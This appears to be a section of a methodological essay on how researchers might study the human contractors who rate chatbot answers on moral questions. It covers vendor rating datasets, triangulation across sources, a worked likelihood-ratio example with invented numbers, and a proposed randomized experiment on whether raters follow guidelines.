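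For the earlier *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) hired about 1,000 Americans through Scale AI. The raters' agreement on helpfulness (kappa) began at 0.465. It reached 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines, the vendor reviewed the work, and the project dropped ratings from people who often disagreed with others. Removing the most disputed answers raised it to 0.791. In total, the vendor and the researchers excluded about half of the ratings. The published dataset contains no annotator identities, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from clearer rules and how much from removing dissenters.

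Such a process probably loses moral disagreement first. Wang and Zeng's team filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and answers, and treated large disagreements as a sign that a task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. The heart tablets case could have been excluded for its safety risk or for the disagreement it caused. HelpSteer3 is therefore good evidence of how a project produces consistent ratings, but not of how much vendor workers disagree about harm.

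The study also gives a hint that vendors influence how their raters judge. Scale AI's raters mostly said that one answer was clearly better, while Translated's more often preferred one answer only slightly. The researchers suggest that Scale may train people, openly or not, to judge more strongly. They add that Translated's raters may have had easier prompts, so the vendors may not be the cause of the difference.

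Two older studies of vendor workers did include harmful content. For *BeaverTails* (2023), 70 full-time crowdworkers judged whether answers were harmless. They and the researchers disagreed most about sensitive subjects, such as gun control and marijuana, and about whether a harmless answer also has to be correct. After the researchers revised the criteria, agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), the research team checked at least 10% of each batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of those ratings. A vendor that wants to be paid therefore has a reason to teach its workers what the researchers think. This fits what workers have told interviewers about guessing what reviewers want.

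These findings suggest that survey panels show more disagreement than a vendor's finished data contain, and that vendor workers privately disagree more than the finished data show. Suppose that at each of two vendors, 30% of raters think answer A is better, but reviewers mark it wrong. The first vendor dismisses those raters, and the second persuades them to submit B. Both deliver data in which everyone chose B, although 30% of the second vendor's raters still think A is better.

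It is harder to tell how other results would apply to vendor raters. Practice may make them contradict themselves less often than survey participants do, or fatigue and changing rules may make them do so more often. The questions that divide raters could also differ, since people disagree over moral issues when they use their own judgment and over gaps in the rules when they apply detailed ones.

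Differences in people's values and definitions probably do carry over to vendor work, since a vendor's raters had moral views before they were hired. A vendor could measure how much its rules and reviewers suppress those views by repeating Röttger's experiment on its own staff. It would give raters the same prompts and randomly assign them either to give their own opinion or to apply the client's guidelines. It would also have to convince them that no reviewer would see the results.

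## How to combine the sources

Leaked rules, interviews and disagreement studies each miss part of how a rater makes a moral decision. Researchers can partly make up for this through triangulation, which means testing one claim against several sources that are likely to have different errors. The errors should differ because sources that share a mistake will agree even if the claim is false.

### How triangulation works

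Social scientists borrowed the idea from geometry in the 1950s. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that psychologists should trust a test only if it agrees with a different way of measuring the same trait. Agreement between two nearly identical tests shows only that they are consistent, and both could still be wrong. Campbell and Fiske described independence as a matter of degree, so two methods can share some errors and still be worth comparing.

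In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy and honesty, and the researchers tried to measure the same traits with a word-association test. The courtesy ratings correlated at 0.74 with the honesty ratings, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, but at only 0.13 with the test's measure of courtesy. The ratings probably reflected a general opinion of each child more than any particular trait. Interviews with people who rate AI output could mislead in the same way. A worker who is angry about unpaid hours may describe the guidelines, the reviewer and the client harshly, and an interviewer could mistake that one grievance for separate problems with all three.

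Campbell and Fiske also expected a test to give different results from tests of other things. A measure of how closely raters follow the guidelines would fail this requirement if it gave the same results as a measure of how closely they follow their reviewers.

Campbell and three other researchers took the argument further in *Unobtrusive Measures* (Webb et al., 1966). They complained that social scientists depended too heavily on interviews and questionnaires, and they collected measures that need nobody's cooperation. For example, a Chicago museum had to replace the floor tiles around an exhibit of hatching chicks every six weeks, while tiles elsewhere in the building lasted for years. The wear showed how popular the chicks were without anyone having to ask. Rating work leaves traces too, such as time logs and the edit history of a guideline.

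Webb and colleagues wanted researchers to give more weight to sources with less error and to sources that don't share each other's biases. They quote the remark that anyone would believe dog tracks in the mud over a hundred witnesses who swore that no dog had passed. By the same reasoning, one dated edit to a guideline can outweigh many raters' memories of when the rule changed.

In *Triangulation* (2015), the sociologist Norman Denzin distinguishes four kinds of triangulation: using different data, investigators, theories and methods. A researcher studying raters could interview people at two vendors, have a colleague analyze the same interviews separately, consider both obedience and persuasion as explanations for a rater's choice, and compare what raters say with their time logs.

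Denzin warns that researchers must first find a common subject to which all the methods apply. Finding one is a serious problem with rating work. Nobody knows which project Surge AI's leaked safety guidance covered, many of the interviewed raters worked for Outlier, and many disagreement studies used volunteers from survey panels. Each source could be right about a different kind of work. The project that Le Bonniec and Casilli planned avoids this problem because all of its material concerns one platform.

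Combining sources does not automatically confirm a finding, even when they cover the same work. *Triangulation and integration* distinguishes combining datasets from claiming to have triangulated. Miceli and Posada, for example, used themes from their 210 instruction documents to build some of the categories for analyzing their interviews, although they also let new categories emerge. Reusing these themes helped them connect what clients wrote with what workers did. It also made agreement between the two sources less surprising, because they were looking in the interviews for things they had already found in the documents.

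### Where the sources agree, clash or are silent

The table shows what evidence each kind of source provides on seven questions about raters. "Yes" means that the source supports answering yes, and "partly" means that it supports that answer only in part. "Disputed" means that people or studies within the source contradict each other, and "silent" means that it contains no direct evidence.

| Question | Fieldwork | Interviews and surveys | Journalism | Guidelines | Legal records and disclosures | Disagreement studies | Overall |
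|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do raters try to predict what a client or reviewer wants? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Silent | Partly | Agree |
| Do rules change during a project? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Silent | Yes | Agree |
| Do time limits cut raters' judgments short? | Silent | Yes | Yes | Silent | Silent | Silent | Agree |
| Do raters' own backgrounds or values affect their labels? | Disputed | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Yes | Clash |
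| Did Google loosen its raters' rule on slurs in 2025? | Silent | Silent | Disputed | Silent | Silent | Silent | Clash |
| Do ratings from GlobalLogic help train Gemini? | Silent | Silent | Disputed | Silent | Silent | Silent | Clash |
| How often do raters submit an answer they think is worse? | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

Two sources that seem to conflict can both be right. For example, the office studies and Scheuerman's study of freelancers reach different conclusions about whether workers' backgrounds matter, but both could be correct, because raters may rely on their own values mainly where the client's wishes are unclear. The results of the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues fit this explanation.

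The two disputes about Google need different evidence. More interviews could help resolve the one over the rule on slurs, because many raters would have seen the rule change. Settling whether Google trains Gemini on the ratings would take a document or a witness from inside Google, because raters never find out.

### What one claim predicts

The last question in the table is the hardest to answer, so it makes a good test of the method. The claim to be tested is that raters follow the guideline when it conflicts with their own moral view. To test it, a researcher has to decide what would make it false. Here, following the guideline means submitting the answer it requires in more than half of the cases where the rater would personally choose another. The claim is false if raters usually submit their own choice, or usually side with a reviewer against the written rule.

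Surge's ban on medical advice creates such a conflict in the case of the father's heart tablets. A rater who thinks the daughter should get answer A has to submit B to follow the guideline.

A leaked guideline with firm rules and warnings against personal opinion is weak evidence that raters obey it. A lab whose raters followed the rules would probably write such a guideline, but a lab whose raters kept ignoring them would have even more reason to include the warnings. Repeated corrections of the same mistake would be evidence against obedience, because they suggest that raters were still making it.

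If the claim is true, raters should describe in interviews how they submitted answers they thought were worse, and they should be able to say which rule required it. If it is false, more of them would describe defending their own choices, or would talk about the reviewer and hardly mention the guideline. Cecilia, a Venezuelan who labeled images, told Miceli and Posada that trainers had instructed her to "think like a machine and not like a human." That fits the claim, though it is better evidence of what the trainers wanted than of what she did.

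Disagreement data could help show whether raters follow the guideline or their own opinions. If they follow the guideline, detailed rules should shift their labels toward the required answer even on items where most people prefer the other one. Otherwise, their labels should resemble those of people giving their own opinions. Röttger and colleagues' detailed rules sharply raised agreement, but each participant labeled the posts under only one set of instructions, so some who followed the rules may have agreed with them anyway. A vendor's finished data would be even weaker evidence, because the vendor may have removed the raters who disagreed.

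### Putting numbers on the evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding supports a claim:

likelihood ratio = P(finding, if the claim is true) / P(finding, if the claim is false)

The researcher starts with the odds she gave the claim before seeing any evidence, then multiplies them by the ratio for each finding. The example below uses invented numbers and starts with even odds, or 1 to 1.

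| Finding | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio | Odds afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked guideline warns against personal opinion | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Interviewed raters say they override their own views | 60% | 20% | 3 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Labels shift toward the rule in disagreement data | 80% | 40% | 2 | 9 to 1 |
| News story quotes raters who say the same | 60% | 20% | 3 | 27 to 1 |

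The first three findings give odds of 9 to 1 (1.5 × 3 × 2), or a probability of 90%. The news story raises the odds to 27 to 1, or about 96%.

The last step is valid only if the reporter's sources are not the workers already interviewed. If they are the same people, the story adds no evidence, so its ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1.

The researcher often won't know who the reporter's sources were. Suppose there is an even chance that they were the same workers, and that those workers would be certain to repeat their account. The probability of the story is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the claim is true, and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. The ratio falls to 1.33, and the odds rise only to 12 to 1, or about 92%.

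Different workers can also share a bias. If a union introduced some members to the interviewer and others to the reporter, both groups might include unusually many people who had argued with a reviewer. Both groups would then probably describe overriding their own views, even if most raters rarely do. The story's true ratio would again be below 3.

The researcher should also check how much the result depends on her guesses. If she uses a ratio of only 1.5 for the interviews and 1.2 for the disagreement data, the first three findings give odds of 2.7 to 1, or 73%. If she keeps the original ratios but starts with a 25% chance that the claim is true, she ends with odds of 3 to 1, or 75%.

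The calculation should also include evidence against the claim. One contractor told Cox about deliberately choosing the worst answers. If that kind of account is one and a half times as likely when the claim is false, its ratio is 2/3, and odds of 9 to 1 fall to 6 to 1, or 86%. That figure looks more exact than it is, since every ratio behind it is a judgment. The calculation is still worthwhile because a researcher has to say what she would expect to find if she were wrong.

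### A joint experiment

A study designed to test the claim would provide better evidence. Webb and colleagues urged social scientists to run randomized experiments wherever they could, because random assignment rules out many rival explanations. A researcher could run such an experiment without a vendor's permission by using general rules that reporters have already published, such as Surge's ban on medical advice, and leaving out anything that might be a live test item.

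She writes 60 invented prompts with two answers each. In 40 of these cases, the guideline clearly requires an answer that many people would reject, and in the other 20 it requires the answer most people would choose anyway. She recruits 300 raters, who first make all 60 choices according to their own opinions. Two weeks later she randomly assigns 100 of them to each of three groups, and everyone judges the same cases in a new order:

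- One group gets no guideline and gives its own opinion again.
- One group applies the leaked guideline.
- One group applies the guideline and gets feedback from a reviewer after every ten cases.

The group without a guideline shows how often people change their minds for no particular reason. In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In about a fifth of those cases, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

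Suppose the researcher looks only at cases where a rater's first choice broke the rule. With invented numbers again, 15% of those choices switch to the required answer in the group without a guideline, 65% in the guideline group and 85% in the feedback group. The guideline would then add 50 percentage points. Without it, 85% of the choices would still have broken the rule, so the guideline changed about 59% of those (50/85). With feedback, the figure is about 82% (70/85). Some raters may remember their first answers and try to stay consistent, which would make the guideline look less effective than it is.

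Agreement rates alone could mislead the researcher. Suppose 90% of raters prefer answer A in a case where the guideline requires B. Without the guideline, two randomly selected raters would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If half of those who prefer A then follow the guideline, 55% will choose B, and agreement will fall to about 50%. The guideline would have changed 45% of the choices while making the raters look less consistent. She should compare the share choosing the required answer as well as the agreement rate.

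The researcher can also test whether raters follow the guideline by comparing groups of people. If they do follow it, the guideline should narrow the gap between, say, two countries. Suppose that without a guideline, 80% of raters in one country and 50% in another choose B about the tablets, and that with one, 95% and 90% do. The gap has shrunk from 30 points to 5. But with 50 raters from each country in each experimental group, the margin of error for a gap on a single case can reach about 20 points, so the researcher would need to compare averages over many cases. She would also need to check whether raters in the two countries read the guideline differently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest differential item functioning analysis, a statistical method for finding items that people from different groups answer differently even though they otherwise judge alike.

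To tell disobedience from misunderstanding, the researcher should ask raters what they think the guideline requires in some of the cases. Raters should also record which rule they applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* identifies only one earlier method that made annotators record the rule, and warns that people may choose a label first and then look for a rule to justify it. The researcher could check for this by having half of the raters name the rule before they choose a label.

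Raters should give their moral reasons separately from their choices. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), a comparison of ethical judgments by people and language models, collected both and let annotators select more than one moral principle. A rater who chooses B about the tablets might select both safety and respect for the father's wishes. If the guideline changes raters' choices but they still give reasons for the other answer, they are probably obeying it without being persuaded.

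Finally, the reviewer should apply the rule more loosely than it is written on ten of the cases. Otherwise the researcher couldn't tell whether participants were following the guideline or the reviewer, a distinction Campbell and Fiske would have asked for. She should tell participants at the start that a reviewer may interpret the rules differently than they do.

### Asking former raters about the contested cases

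The experiment would show which cases divide people but not whether vendor workers would see them the same way. The researcher could show a dozen cases to about 20 former vendor raters. She would include the cases that split the guideline group most evenly, those where feedback changed the most choices, and a few that caused no dispute. She would not tell the raters how the experiment's participants had answered. Ideally, the interviewer wouldn't know either, because an interviewer who knew could lead the raters toward the experiment's results.

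For each case, the former raters would say which answer they prefer, which they would have submitted at work, and why. The anthropologist Nick Seaver, who studied engineers building music recommendation systems, asked them to explain basic methods he already understood, as he describes in Social Science Space's *Nick Seaver on Dissecting the Algorithmic Organism* (2018). People use comparisons when they teach, and his interviewees likened their work to gardening, plumbing and policing. Similarly, a former rater asked to teach the interviewer how to judge the heart tablets case might reveal whether she thought of rating as giving advice, marking homework or guessing a password.

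The researcher should recruit former raters beyond the unions and forums that earlier studies used, and ask each one whether they have already spoken to a reporter or another researcher. Their old confidentiality agreements would still apply, so they should discuss only the invented cases and the printed rules.

### Results that would count against the claim

Before the experiment, the researcher should write down which results would count against the claim. The clearest would be that raters correctly state what the guideline requires but still submit their own choice in more than half of the cases where the two conflict. Another would be that the guideline group chooses the required answer no more often than the group without a guideline. If a gap between countries were just as wide with the guideline as without it, raters in at least one country might be relying on their own values.

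If raters follow the reviewer in the ten cases where the reviewer departs from the rule, the claim is wrong as worded, and "Raters follow whoever checks their work" would be more accurate. If most of the former vendor raters say they would have submitted the answer they preferred, and can explain how they got such choices past a reviewer, a positive result from the experiment might not apply to paid work.

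A finding that experiment participants follow a written guideline would probably be easier to apply to vendor workers than a finding that they ignore it. Participants have little to lose by ignoring the guideline, so if they follow it, workers with an income to protect probably do too, at least where reviewers enforce the guideline as written. Participants who ignore it might behave differently if a low score could keep them from getting their next task.

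### Whether scattered sources can be ethnography

Even if the experiment worked perfectly, ethnographers would disagree about whether this kind of research counts as ethnography. Some think scattered evidence can be enough. Rubinstein (1998), in *Methodological Challenges in the Ethnographic Study of Multilateral Peacekeeping*, quotes the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who argued that people studying powerful institutions might have "to abandon, or at least subordinate" participant observation. Gusterson proposed "polymorphous engagement", which spreads research across several sites, some of them virtual.

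The best reason for working this way comes from Seaver, who argues that the thing under study may itself be scattered. He found that programmers often work on small pieces of a system and feel remote from the whole, so even an insider's view is partial. He recommends interviewing people in different positions, taking part as much as possible, and going to conferences and hackathons, where people talk about work that their companies keep private. He also points out that ethnographers have studied secretive groups such as Freemasons and stage magicians. *Nick Seaver* (2021), a summary of a conversation about "patchwork ethnography", presents distributed, occasional fieldwork as a principled way to study a patchy subject rather than just a compromise. Rating work is a good example of such a subject because one moral rule may pass from a lab to a vendor, then to a reviewer and a rater working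 at home, and no single office contains the whole process.

But Seaver's patchwork included a good deal of time with engineers. He visited their labs, traveled to conferences with them and spent stretches of time in their offices. The available evidence on chatbot rating comes from many sources, but in none of them does a researcher watch vendor raters choose between two answers to a moral question. More documents and interviews would not fill that gap. It seems fair to call such work ethnographic if it includes some sustained observation, perhaps of former raters doing invented tasks together. Without any, "document and interview study" would be a more accurate name.

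Other scholars think nothing replaces fieldwork. In *On Ethnographic Authority*, Clifford (1983) calls it an "unusually sensitive method" because researchers experience the difficulties of translation bodily as well as intellectually. He also acknowledges that actual fieldwork rarely lives up to the myth of it.

Rubinstein's own research with United Nations military observers in Egypt shows how patience can improve access. He sat in the bar at their Cairo headquarters for four or five hours a day, four days a week, for six weeks. He couldn't buy anyone a drink because the bar took only vouchers, which he wasn't entitled to buy. Most of the observers were guarded, and some suspected him of planning a bestseller. But they got used to him, and he found that some shared his interest in computers and guitars. The commander had told him that he could not travel with the observers in UN vehicles,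 but this restriction largely disappeared in practice, which a visitor who came for one interview would not have learned.

This is a strong argument for being present among raters, and it shows a weakness in the likelihood calculation. A researcher can only calculate the odds of a claim she has thought of. Someone who spent months with raters might discover that they rarely think about a conflict between the guideline and their conscience, and instead worry about something no outsider would have asked about.

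Being on site has limits too. Rubinstein spent those weeks in the building's only public room, and a fieldworker at a vendor could likewise sit near raters for months without seeing a prompt. She also couldn't learn from one office how common a habit is across dozens of vendors. Rubinstein agrees with Gusterson that many questions about powerful or complex institutions require other strategies. Being on site is hard to replace for learning how raters come to understand a rule, but the experiment would better measure how often a rule changes their choices.

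Interpretive critics object to triangulation itself because they doubt that different sources converge on a single fact. Denzin summarizes several versions of this objection. David Silverman argued that every social action belongs to its own situation, so nobody can observe the same one twice. Egon Guba and Yvonna Lincoln thought it a mistake to expect one investigator to corroborate another. Laurel Richardson preferred the image of a crystal to a triangle, because what people see in a crystal depends on where they look from. Denzin has come to share much of this view and now treats triangulation as a way to deepen understanding and as an alternative to validation.

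Critics of combining sources into a single probability have a good case when the question is whether a rater "follows the guideline". A lab may mean that the rater's label matches the expected one, a reviewer may mean that the rater cited the right rule, and the rater may mean staying out of trouble. A leaked document, a set of labels and an interview could each describe one of these accurately, so combining them would average the answers to three different questions.

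The researcher can avoid this by wording the claim narrowly, which is why the experiment counts only cases where a rater preferred one answer and submitted the other. If a rater said on Monday that answer A was better and submitted B two weeks later under a rule requiring it, every source should agree that she did so, but they need not agree on what it meant to her. One rater may have felt she was betraying the daughter, while another may have come to think the rule was right, and a researcher who asked them both should report both answers.
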